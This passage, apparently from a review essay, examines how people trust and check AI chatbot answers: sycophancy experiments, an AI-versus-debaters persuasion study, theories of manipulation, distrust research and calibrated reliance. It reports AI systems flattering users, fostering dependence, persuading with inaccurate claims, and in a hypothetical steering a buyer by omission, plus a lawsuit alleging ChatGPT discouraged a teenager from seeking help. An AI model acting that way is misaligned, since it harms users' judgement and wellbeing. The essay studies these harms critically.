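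Narwane and colleagues use the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* to show how design that aims to be agreeable and helpful could cause harm without any trick that a user would recognise as one. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT became his main companion, reinforced his dependence on it and discouraged him from turning to his family or to professionals. The case was still open when Narwane and colleagues wrote.

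They also describe users as partly producing their own deception, and hope that people who see this can stop taking part. The paper argues for a position without offering data, so whether awareness helps remains open. The idea is more plausible for an adult who enjoys an imaginary conversation than for a child or a person in crisis, and Narwane and colleagues acknowledge that children are less able to resist. Cinema also differs from a chatbot because its illusion of movement ends with the film, and viewers don't ask a film for advice about their medicines. The woman can enjoy the chatbot's warm tone without harm until she starts to treat it as evidence that what the chatbot says about ibuprofen is true.

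### Agreement as a product

Sycophancy extends a model's friendly manner from its tone to its claims. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with users when it should correct them, even if no one intends this. Tarsney quotes a definition from Park and his colleagues that says a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs "as a way of promoting an outcome different than seeking the truth". Sycophancy fits this definition well because the outcome it promotes is the user's approval.

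The best evidence here about how sycophancy affects judgement comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which reports two preregistered experiments. (Researchers who preregister publish their plan before collecting data, so they can't pick a favourable analysis afterwards.) In the first experiment, 804 people considered hypothetical quarrels. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic AI model or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards they said how much they thought they had been in the right, whether they intended to repair the relationship, and whether they would use the model again.

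Sycophantic replies made people less inclined to put things right and encouraged dependence on the model. Some participants were no doubt in the right, and replies that agreed with them were correct. But participants were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have had equally good cases on average, and a difference between their judgements reflects the model they talked to rather than the merits of their cases. The experiments measured intentions, which people don't always carry out. Even so, the results suggest that users may not abandon chatbots that serve them badly, because the replies that worsened people's intentions also gave them reason to come back.

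The effects over months are less clear. According to Mirsky and colleagues, people who choose to use chatbots heavily are also more dependent on them, but the research has not shown that the kind of chatbot researchers assigned them caused this dependence. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

### Arguing against the champions

A sycophantic model leaves people's views unchanged or slightly stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can change people's views. Its four preregistered experiments, run with the UK AI Security Institute from October 2025 to May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

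In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or one of several current AI models, which the researchers had instructed to argue with facts and evidence. Participants were not told whether their persuader was a human or an AI, so Simon's first form of deception was at least possible. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

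The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows the shift each group achieved, in points on the scale, compared with the control group.

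| Human persuaders | Their shift | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, and the others come from pooled results. The debaters did slightly better after coaching, but the gain could have been due to chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, none had a larger effect than the AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

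The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. Without the limit, it answered in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limit, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups and versions of AI that the researchers compared, this number predicted persuasive effect very closely. Thirteen is a small sample, and the slow AI differed from the fast one in more than its claims, but participants' ratings also suggest that information mattered. Under the limit, their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7. Warmth seems to have mattered less here than one might expect from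 the work on banal deception.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

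In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, who came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective refers to these increases, not to the total amount people gave.

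Most of this wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers in writing, and a canvasser on the doorstep or a friend might be more persuasive. For persuasion in elections and markets, how often people talk to such systems probably matters more than how far a single conversation moves them.

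### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, so influence isn't manipulation just because it works. A doctor who convinces a patient to take her tablets, using good reasons that the patient can weigh, has persuaded her unobjectionably. One familiar account explains manipulation as trickery, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds useful for cases like a fraudster who writes messages with AI. The account fits less well when the system itself produces a manipulative effect that no one intended, which the article suggests may turn out to be the greater threat.

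Two other approaches don't require intention. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) focuses on the process of persuasion and holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making, so it is harmful even before it has bad consequences. Tarsney focuses on the result. He considers a statement manipulative if it tends to lead a person to a choice that, with full information and time to think, she would regard as worse than the one she would have made otherwise. He objects to using bypassed deliberation as the test because people also follow the advice of a very trustworthy adviser without deliberating, and that need not be manipulation. He doesn't require secrecy either, since people know what advertisements are for and buy things anyway.

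Suppose the woman asks which paracetamol to buy. The chatbot lists the merits of a well-known brand but doesn't mention that the pharmacy's own version contains the same drug at a third of the price. She buys the brand, though she would otherwise have bought the cheaper one. Everything the chatbot said was true, but her choice still counts as manipulated on Tarsney's account if she would think it worse once she knew about the cheaper version. Mirsky and colleagues warn that personal assistants could steer their users in the same way, by selecting what to tell them. Her choice would also count as manipulated on a process account if the chatbot exploited her assumption that it would mention an obvious alternative.

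The accounts differ when a chatbot uses exaggerated figures to frighten a smoker into quitting. By Tarsney's result test, the chatbot has deceived her about the risk but has not manipulated her into quitting, because she would endorse the choice on reflection. By a process test, it has manipulated her, though for her own good. The process test seems closer to what people resent in such cases, but the result test is easier to apply to a program because a researcher can inform people fully and ask what they would choose.

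The two tests need different evidence, and the persuasion experiments don't fully provide it for either. Nobody asked donors whether they would endorse their gift after reading up on the charity. That people gave no more in September doesn't show regret, since people also forget good arguments. Judging the process would require knowing why more claims persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues name three possibilities that their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In both cases the listener is responding to reasons, though some may be false. The third possibility is that people take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A system that produces 37 claims faster than anyone can check them would then be exploiting a shortcut in the listener's judgement, even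 if all 37 are true.

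## Does distrust help people catch errors and resist manipulation?

People who believe nothing they hear avoid being fooled by false claims, but they also learn nothing from true ones. Distrust is more useful if it makes people better at finding the false claims. Social psychologists tested this idea with word lists, number puzzles and photographs of untrustworthy-looking faces long before generative AI. More recently, researchers have tested it with advice that people believed came from an AI.

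### Thinking of the opposite

People recognise a word such as "night" slightly faster if they have just read a related word such as "dark". In *Encoding under Trust and Distrust*, Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) found that when "dark" appeared with a sign of distrust, such as a narrow-eyed face, people recognised "light" faster instead. The distrust was unrelated to the meaning of the words, and people could not prepare for it. The researchers concluded that distrust automatically prompts the question "and what if the information were false?"

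If the woman with the bad back distrusts an answer that ibuprofen is safe with her tablets, she should therefore think sooner that it might be dangerous. But if the chatbot had correctly answered that ibuprofen was risky, distrust would make her think that it might be safe. Distrust gives her an alternative to consider, but no information about which answer is right.

In two of the three experiments in *The value of distrust* (Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, 2008), people predicted an outcome from two cues over many trials and learned after each trial whether they had been right. The task resembles predicting how well applicants will do in a job from their motivation and education. Most people expect both to help, so they take longer to discover a rule in which education counts against an applicant. The third experiment used matchstick arithmetic puzzles. As predicted, distrust made people more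 alert to rules they did not expect. The theory also predicts that trusting people do better where the usual rules hold. Asking AI about common drugs is probably such a situation, since most of the answers are right.

Mayer and Mussweiler (2011) report in *Suspicious Spirits, Flexible Minds* that distrust can also make people think more flexibly. They primed people with distrust too briefly for them to notice. This made people less creative when they thought others would see their ideas, but tended to make them more creative in private, and a second study with another method confirmed the private benefit. Two further studies found that distrust led people to draw categories more broadly and to connect more distant ideas. This kind of thinking can probably help someone come up with more reasons an answer might be wrong, though they still have to check whether it is.

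The study that comes closest to testing whether people find errors uses a well-known number puzzle. The experimenter shows people the series 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind it. Most guess "add two" and test the guess with a series that fits it, such as 8-10-12. They are told the series is correct, but this doesn't reveal their mistake, because the actual rule is only that the numbers increase. Testing a series that breaks their guess but still increases, such as 8-10-18, would have shown them that the guess was too narrow.

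Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014), in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, gave this puzzle to 347 Israeli adults after asking how far they thought people can be trusted. Of the least trusting quarter, 69% tried at least one series that broke their own guess, compared with 49% of the most trusting quarter. Of the 192 people who tried such a series, 33 found the rule, compared with 2 of the 155 who did not. Yet the least trusting quarter did not find the rule significantly more often than the most trusting quarter. Those rates imply that about 12% of the least trusting and 9% of the most trusting should succeed, a difference too small to detect reliably in groups of about ninety people. The benefit of being a distrustful person was therefore small, even on a puzzle that suits distrust very well.

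In their second study, 38 students looked at a single face, supposedly for a memory test, and then did the puzzle. Twelve of the 20 who saw an untrustworthy face tried to disprove their own guess, compared with three of the 18 who saw a trustworthy one. Six of the 20 found the rule, compared with one of the 18, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Distrust changed how students tested their first guess but did not improve the guess itself, since all 20 began with an obvious one. They could test it because the experimenter marked every series as right or wrong, whereas a chatbot user has to look the answer up to get that feedback.

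*Cognition is a matter of trust* (Mayo, 2015) reviewed this research and described a "distrust mindset" that an untrustworthy source, an unrelated context or a person's own character can trigger. In this mindset, the alternatives that come to mind weaken the original idea, so people no longer simply follow its implications. The evidence for this theory is uncertain. Several famous priming effects from those years disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments with more people, and a result that rests on 38 students and two faces should be tested in the same way before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

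### Gullible or stubborn by default

Whether people need more distrust depends on how much they already have. The communication researcher Timothy Levine defends the truth default, the tendency to believe others, which Zhan and colleagues count among the biases that designers exploit. He thinks believing others is sensible because most people are honest most of the time, even though it means occasionally being deceived. His truth-default theory implies that a user who believes a chatbot's false answer has not been unusually careless, because the answer was fluent and polite and nothing in it made her suspicious.

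In 2010 Dan Sperber and several colleagues argued that people have ways of guarding against error and deceit, which they called epistemic vigilance. They reasoned that people would not have gone on listening to each other if listening had mostly harmed them. People consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, they argued, and compare what they hear with what they already believe. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, later argued in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much harder to influence than most of us assume. He thinks that when their vigilance fails, it more often makes them reject something true than believe something false.

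Mayo's view is closer to Mercier's. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle* (Mayo, 2019) reviews evidence that people often reject false information spontaneously, contrary to the common claim that they accept information more easily than they reject it. *Trust or distrust* (Mayo, 2024) treats the habit of believing as dependent on context, with people shifting to rejection once they are in a distrustful frame of mind. On that view, Levine and Mercier may both be right, but about people in different frames of mind.

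The two accounts suggest opposite remedies. If users believe chatbots by default, a warning could make them suspicious of smooth answers they would otherwise accept. If they already reject too much, the same warning will make them reject more true answers. Levine's defence of believing by default also depends on how often speakers are honest. For a chatbot, the equivalent is how often it is accurate, which varies greatly by topic. Participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were somewhat suspicious, but their suspicion was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was inaccurate, so making them more suspicious would not obviously help them.

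### Telling true from false, or rejecting more of both

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two meanings of "being critical". Sensitivity is how well someone tells true answers from false ones. Bias is how inclined they are to accept answers, whether true or false.

Suppose a reader judges how plausible each answer seems and accepts those above some threshold. True answers seem more plausible on average, but some truths sound odd and some falsehoods sound fine. Distrust raises the threshold, so the reader accepts fewer falsehoods but also fewer truths. She gets better at telling them apart only if the difference in plausibility between them grows, for example because she has learned some pharmacology and the answers are about drugs.

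In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 80 are true. A trusting reader accepts 90% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones. A distrustful reader who is equally good at telling true from false accepts 60% of the true answers and about 22% of the false ones.

| | Trusting reader | Distrustful reader |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 72 | 48 |
| True answers rejected | 8 | 32 |
| False answers accepted | 12 | about 4 |
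| False answers rejected | 8 | about 16 |
| Right decisions | 80 | about 64 |

The 22% comes from the usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of true answers accepted) − z(share of false answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The trusting reader's d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03. The distrustful reader's first number is 0.25, so her second must be about −0.78 to give the same d′, which corresponds to a share of 22%.

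The distrustful reader catches roughly eight more falsehoods but rejects 24 more truths. Her distrust therefore helps only if accepting a falsehood does about three times as much harm as rejecting a truth. Sometimes it does far more, as with a wrong dose of chemotherapy. But rejecting a truth can be just as harmful, as in the woman's question about ibuprofen. If she disbelieves a correct warning and takes the tablets anyway, she risks the same harm to her kidneys as if she had believed a false reassurance.

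The result also depends on how accurate the source is. If only half of the answers are true, the distrustful reader makes 69 right decisions and the trusting one 65, so distrust is better even when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If 95% are true, blanket distrust is better only if accepting a false answer is more than about fifteen times as harmful as rejecting a true one. A habit of distrust that served people well with an unreliable chatbot can therefore harm them as the chatbot improves.

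A reader who still accepts 90% of the true answers but only 30% of the false ones makes 86 right decisions, without rejecting any more true answers. To tell this kind of improvement from a shift in the threshold for accepting answers, researchers have to measure how an intervention affects people's acceptance of true answers as well as false ones. In a study that shows people only false answers, someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

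### Telling people to be sceptical of an AI

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, measured both trust and distrust. Their 131 participants first sorted 216 pictures alone. Some sorted coloured shapes by rules they had to learn, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. In a second session, they sorted the pictures again with advice they believed came from an AI, though the researchers had made it up. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

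Everyone read that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that its errors can be obvious to humans, that intuition helps with the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The other group was encouraged to use the AI's advice.

Peters and Scharlau expected the cautious group to do better. Both groups improved with the advice, but d′ rose by 0.85 in the cautious group and by 0.89 in the other. Wrong advice may have harmed the cautious group slightly less, though that difference could be chance. Right advice helped them less, and that difference was clearer. The cautious group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, while the other group accepted 46% and 86%. The instruction barely changed what people did, and it seems to have made them slightly less willing to accept advice in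 general rather than better at telling right advice from wrong. Only one of the four sub-experiments (two sets of pictures, each used in the laboratory and online) favoured the instruction.

Differences between individuals show the same pattern. Participants who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice but also gained less from right advice, and the reverse held for those who reported more trust. The correlations are moderate, between about 0.25 and 0.4, but they are what one would expect if distrust mainly sets the threshold for accepting advice.

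According to the results section, people's trust fell and their distrust rose as the advice got worse, though the abstract says the opposite. Both changed little when the advice's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, and changed noticeably only when it fell further. Neither recovered when the advice improved again. Yet participants then performed as well with the advice as they had at the start, so they seem to have kept using it despite trusting it less.

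Chatbots carry a small-print disclaimer that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau doubt that it has much effect, and report mixed evidence from other studies. In a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues, a disclaimer shown before the conversation did not change what people thought of a chatbot's output. In another 2024 study, Bo and colleagues kept the disclaimer in view throughout, and learners relied less on wrong answers. A reminder at the moment of decision may work better than one that people read beforehand and forget, though the two studies differed in other ways.

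The participants in the picture experiments also had little basis for judging the AI's advice. The AI gave its verdict without reasons. Working alone, the participants averaged a d′ of 0.95, about the same as the two imaginary readers above, so their own impressions were often no more reliable than the advice they were supposed to question.

### When people can see for themselves

The case for warnings is stronger where the user could do the task unaided. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether pictures of tissue showed more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, always those with the same 40/60 or 60/40 mixture. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

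Each of the 175 students in the first experiment read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people read either a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes or no warning. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that never had AI advice. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample on which the AI was wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

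| Experiment | AI on: warned | AI on: not warned | AI off: warned | AI off: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (told "20% wrong") | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

People who never had the AI misclassified 4% of these samples in the first phase of the third experiment and 6% in the second phase. The AI's advice therefore made people less accurate on these samples, and part of this effect persisted after the advice stopped.

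Warnings helped in the first two experiments, but in the third, a preregistered replication, they made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people afterwards, because the unwarned group then differed significantly from those who had worked alone and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups still did not differ significantly from each other. One comparison can narrowly reach significance and another narrowly miss it without any real difference between the two groups, so the third experiment is weak support for a lasting benefit. The advice to state an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy also needs more evidence. Students who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of the misleading samples while the AI was on. This rate was between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either.

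In the first experiment, where the warnings worked, people classified the other samples about equally well with or without a warning, so they had rejected bad advice without also rejecting good advice. They could probably tell the two apart better because the correct answer was visible in the picture. Someone who stopped deferring to the AI could judge the picture herself, and she was more accurate than the AI on the samples where its advice was wrong. The people in Peters and Scharlau's study had no such way to judge the advice. The two studies used different tasks, but if the comparison holds, distrust should help a pharmacist who reads a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen more than it helps her customer.

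People can also know roughly how often a system fails without recognizing when it does. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but they had followed its bad advice most often. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had worked with the AI said they had noticed errors.

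People may even react to an error without making use of it. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) showed 51 students pairs of shapes with labels supposedly from an AI. The researchers estimated the students' available visual attention from how well they could tell which shape came first. Attention fell when both labels were wrong, which suggests that the students registered the errors at some level. The researchers found no sign that this helped the students judge the labels afterwards.

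Warnings can also backfire when the system is good. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. Distrust of this kind leads people to reject true information to guard against a problem that isn't there.

### Labels and games

Another idea is to label AI-written text and let people draw their own conclusions. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). The label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had really written them. This shift in bias was fairly small, and labelling headlines as false had about three times the effect. People seem to have assumed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had written the whole thing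 with no human supervision, so a label that said what the AI had done might make people doubt true headlines less.

Labels appear to have even less effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that the writer was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the writer. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, and the arguments moved opinion by almost ten points on average, whatever the label said. The word "expert" may have offset some of the suspicion that the word "AI" aroused. People may also judge an argument by its content, whereas a headline gives them little to judge except its source.

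Training people to spot misinformation has run into the difficulty that the 100 answers illustrate. Games such as *Bad News* teach players the tricks of misinformation by having them spread invented stories, and early evaluations reported that players then rated fake news as less reliable. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five of those studies using signal detection methods. When the true and false items were comparable, players had become more likely to call any item false but no better at telling them apart, apparently because such training mainly teaches people that deception is common.

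Even a perfect ability to tell true statements from false ones would not protect people from all manipulation. When the chatbot steered the woman to the more expensive paracetamol, it said nothing false. She would have needed to question why it recommended that brand. Paaßen and colleagues think this kind of reason can justify distrust, regardless of how distrust affects accuracy.

### Suspicion without a verdict

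*Suspending judgment to create value* (2010), a paper on negotiation, defines distrust as a negative expectation about someone's motives, and suspicion as uncertainty about what those motives are. In its experiments, suspicious people considered more possible motives than either trusting or distrusting people did, and they were more willing to look for information. Distrustful people have less reason to look because they have already reached a view of the other person's motives. Pairs of negotiators in which one was suspicious and the other trusting also reached better joint deals.

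Negotiators can question each other, and each has something to gain from a deal. Users can ask a chatbot why it recommended a brand, but its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Suspicious users would have to question something else, such as whether the developer earns money from the recommendation.

Mayo reaches a similar conclusion about disinformation, although she has spent two decades studying the benefits of distrust. She writes that distrust can counteract the habit of believing but can also feed belief in disinformation. Someone who disbelieves every health authority has to get information elsewhere, and may come across a conspiracy theory first. Mayo suggests an evaluative mindset instead, in which people ask whether a statement is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. Hebrew University's *Trust or Distrust*, a press release about her review, calls this mindset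 "Cartesian", presumably after Descartes's view that people first understand a statement and only then accept or reject it. The press release says that the approach has shown promise in separating true information from false, but Mayo's own summary says only that such mindsets may prove more effective.

Even people with an evaluative mindset need grounds for judging an answer. In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) argue that to avoid relying on a wrong answer, people need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on it, and that a mere lack of trust doesn't supply these. Explanations, which designers usually add to increase trust, can also give people grounds for distrust by exposing errors they would otherwise miss. A link can do the same. If the woman opens it and finds that the page doesn't mention lisinopril, she has a reason to doubt this answer in particular,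 and she can reject it without raising her threshold for everything the chatbot tells her. But opening the link takes a minute, and she is unlikely to do it for every answer.

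## How much should a user rely on an answer, and when should they check it?

Luhmann argued that trust simplifies life. A user who verifies every sentence a chatbot writes might as well have looked everything up herself, but if she never checks, she accepts the wrong answers along with the right ones. Pilots and factory workers had the same problem with automatic controllers long before chatbots. Research on automation recommends calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants.

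### Too much trust and too little

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Chatbot users can make either mistake, by accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance).

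Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload and self-confidence. A company therefore can't tell whether people rely on its chatbot sensibly by asking how they feel about it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

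Lee and See call trust well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. They call trust that falls short of this "distrust", even if the person has no negative expectation and merely underrates the system. But trust that matches a system's average performance can still be too high or too low for a particular kind of question. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions about common drugs correctly and 60% of questions about rare ones, and four in five of a user's questions are about common drugs. The chatbot is then right 88% of the time overall. If the user assumes it is 88% reliable on every question, she trusts it slightly too little on a common drug such as ibuprofen and far too much on a rare one.

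Lee and See call this poor resolution, because large differences in capability change her trust only a little. They also want trust to be specific to a function and a moment. For example, she might rely on the chatbot more to translate a leaflet than to work out a dose, and reassess her trust when the developer replaces the model. This is harder with a chatbot than with an older machine such as an autopilot, which has labelled modes, because a chatbot handles every subject through the same text box and in the same tone. Heersmink and colleagues add that users can't see how the model works, and may not stop to wonder because the conversation flows so easily.

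People who trust readily are not necessarily worse at judging when to check an answer. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers, when the machine's reliability stayed constant. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

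### Two ratios

A simple way to measure reliance is to count how often people agree with right advice and with wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that someone may agree with a machine only because she already thought the same. They therefore ask people to answer alone, show them the advice, and let them answer again. Two ratios describe what people do when the advice contradicts their first answer:

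relative AI reliance = times the user was wrong and adopted right advice ÷ times the user was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the user was right and resisted wrong advice ÷ times the user was right and the advice was wrong

There is some under-reliance if the first ratio is below 100%, and some over-reliance if the second ratio is below 100%. Say the woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines, sees the chatbot's answers, and then decides whether to keep her own. She keeps her answer whenever the chatbot agrees with it.

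| Her first answer | Chatbot's answer | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 21 out of 30, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. With the chatbot's help she gets 80 questions right, up from 65 on her own, but the chatbot alone got 85, so she would have done better to copy it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. To reach that standard, she has to reject wrong advice more often than right advice, but she rejected right advice nine times and wrong advice four. If she had adopted 27 of the 30 right answers and resisted 6 of the 10 wrong ones, she would have scored 88.

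Judging a chatbot's answers case by case helps only when something distinguishes the wrong ones, such as a question about a rare drug. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow the machine if it is better than they are on average, and never if it is worse.

In their own experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a conventional classifier, not a language model. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Without explanations, people switched to the classifier's answer 30% of the time when it correctly disagreed with them, and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. When the display also highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier, these figures were 39% and 69%. The increase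 in switching to correct advice was only just statistically significant, and the small decrease in resisting wrong advice could be due to chance.

A design can also do well on one ratio and badly on another. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people given explanations containing examples were more likely to adopt right advice than people given explanations that listed features, but less likely to resist wrong advice than people given no explanation. A company could therefore make the same design look like a success or a failure by publishing only one of the ratios. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes these ratios as one of three main approaches and notes that there is limited research on whether they are valid across fields. The ratios also fit chatbots imperfectly, because people often ask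 a chatbot when they have no answer of their own. The woman, for example, had no view about ibuprofen and lisinopril that the chatbot could contradict.

### When a check is worth its cost

A user deciding whether to check an answer can start with the expected losses. Suppose she asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa for a holiday, and she will lose a £500 flight if it wrongly tells her she doesn't. Suppose also that about 2% of such answers are wrong, and that looking at the embassy's website would reveal 90% of the errors and take time she values at £5.

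If she doesn't check, her expected loss is 2% of £500, or £10. If she does, only a tenth of the errors get past her, so the expected loss falls to £1. The check saves her £9 on average and costs £5, so she should do it. In general, a check is worth doing when

chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

If only 0.5% of such answers are wrong, the same check saves £2.25 on average, less than it costs, so she should book without checking. She would break even at an error rate of about 1.1%.

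The loss in the formula is the average loss from a wrong answer, which can be much smaller than the worst case. Suppose a serious reaction to ibuprofen would be as bad for her as losing £5,000, but only one wrong answer in a hundred would cause one. The average loss is then £50. If opening the drug regulator's page takes a minute and she values a minute at 20p, a check that finds 90% of errors is worthwhile once more than about 0.4% of answers are wrong. Wrong answers do more harm to someone with weak kidneys, who should therefore check even if errors are rarer.

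A poor check is often not worth even a small cost. If she asks a second chatbot that shares most of the first one's mistakes and would catch only 20% of the errors about visas, the expected saving falls from £9 to £2. A check can also lead her to reject a right answer. If the embassy's website is confusing enough to make her reject 1% of right answers, and each time she spends £200 on a visa she didn't need, the expected saving falls by almost £2.

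The chance of error is the hardest part to estimate. A benchmark score applies only to the benchmark's questions, and a user's own experience includes only the errors she noticed. But she rarely needs an exact figure. If checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.4%, she doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 2% or 5%.

Checks also come in different sizes. Degenhardt (2026), in *Trust, Reliance and Large Language Models*, lists six things a person can do with a model's output:

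- use it without vetting
- check it quickly
- apply heuristics
- ask an expert
- verify it scientifically
- discard it

The woman might use a suggested synonym without checking it and give the visa answer a quick check. As a heuristic, she might doubt any exact dose that comes without a source. She could ask a pharmacist about a drug she has never taken before. A hospital that wants to use the chatbot on its wards could verify it scientifically by testing it on hundreds of drug questions with known answers. It makes sense to discard an answer that is worth less than it would cost to use safely. In the visa example, relying on the answer costs £10 on average without a check and £6 with one, so if it saves her only £3 worth of time, she should ignore it and go straight to the embassy.

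Degenhardt says people have to choose a method according to risk and importance, and accept its drawbacks. Adapting a saying by Alberto Brandolini, he warns that assessing a model's output may take several orders of magnitude more energy than producing it. He gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible for long texts. A chatbot can write a literature review with 40 references in a minute, while reading all 40 papers takes weeks. The reader should compare the effort of checking with the loss it would prevent, and with the effort of writing the review without the chatbot. The effort of generating the text doesn't matter to this decision. Degenhardt also says that outputs don't count as results until someone has assessed them, which seems inconsistent with the first option on his list.

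Even people who know the risk skip checking when it is tedious. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, includes a small survey in which 31 of 75 researchers who used AI said they came across invented references often or very often. Yet 13 of those 75 researchers cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 39 of 94 authors copied reference entries without checking them. Most of these researchers could have started with a quicker check than reading the paper, such as searching for its title. A quick check that finds half the errors also halves the benefit of any slower check that follows, and often makes the slower check unnecessary.

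### What makes people believe an answer

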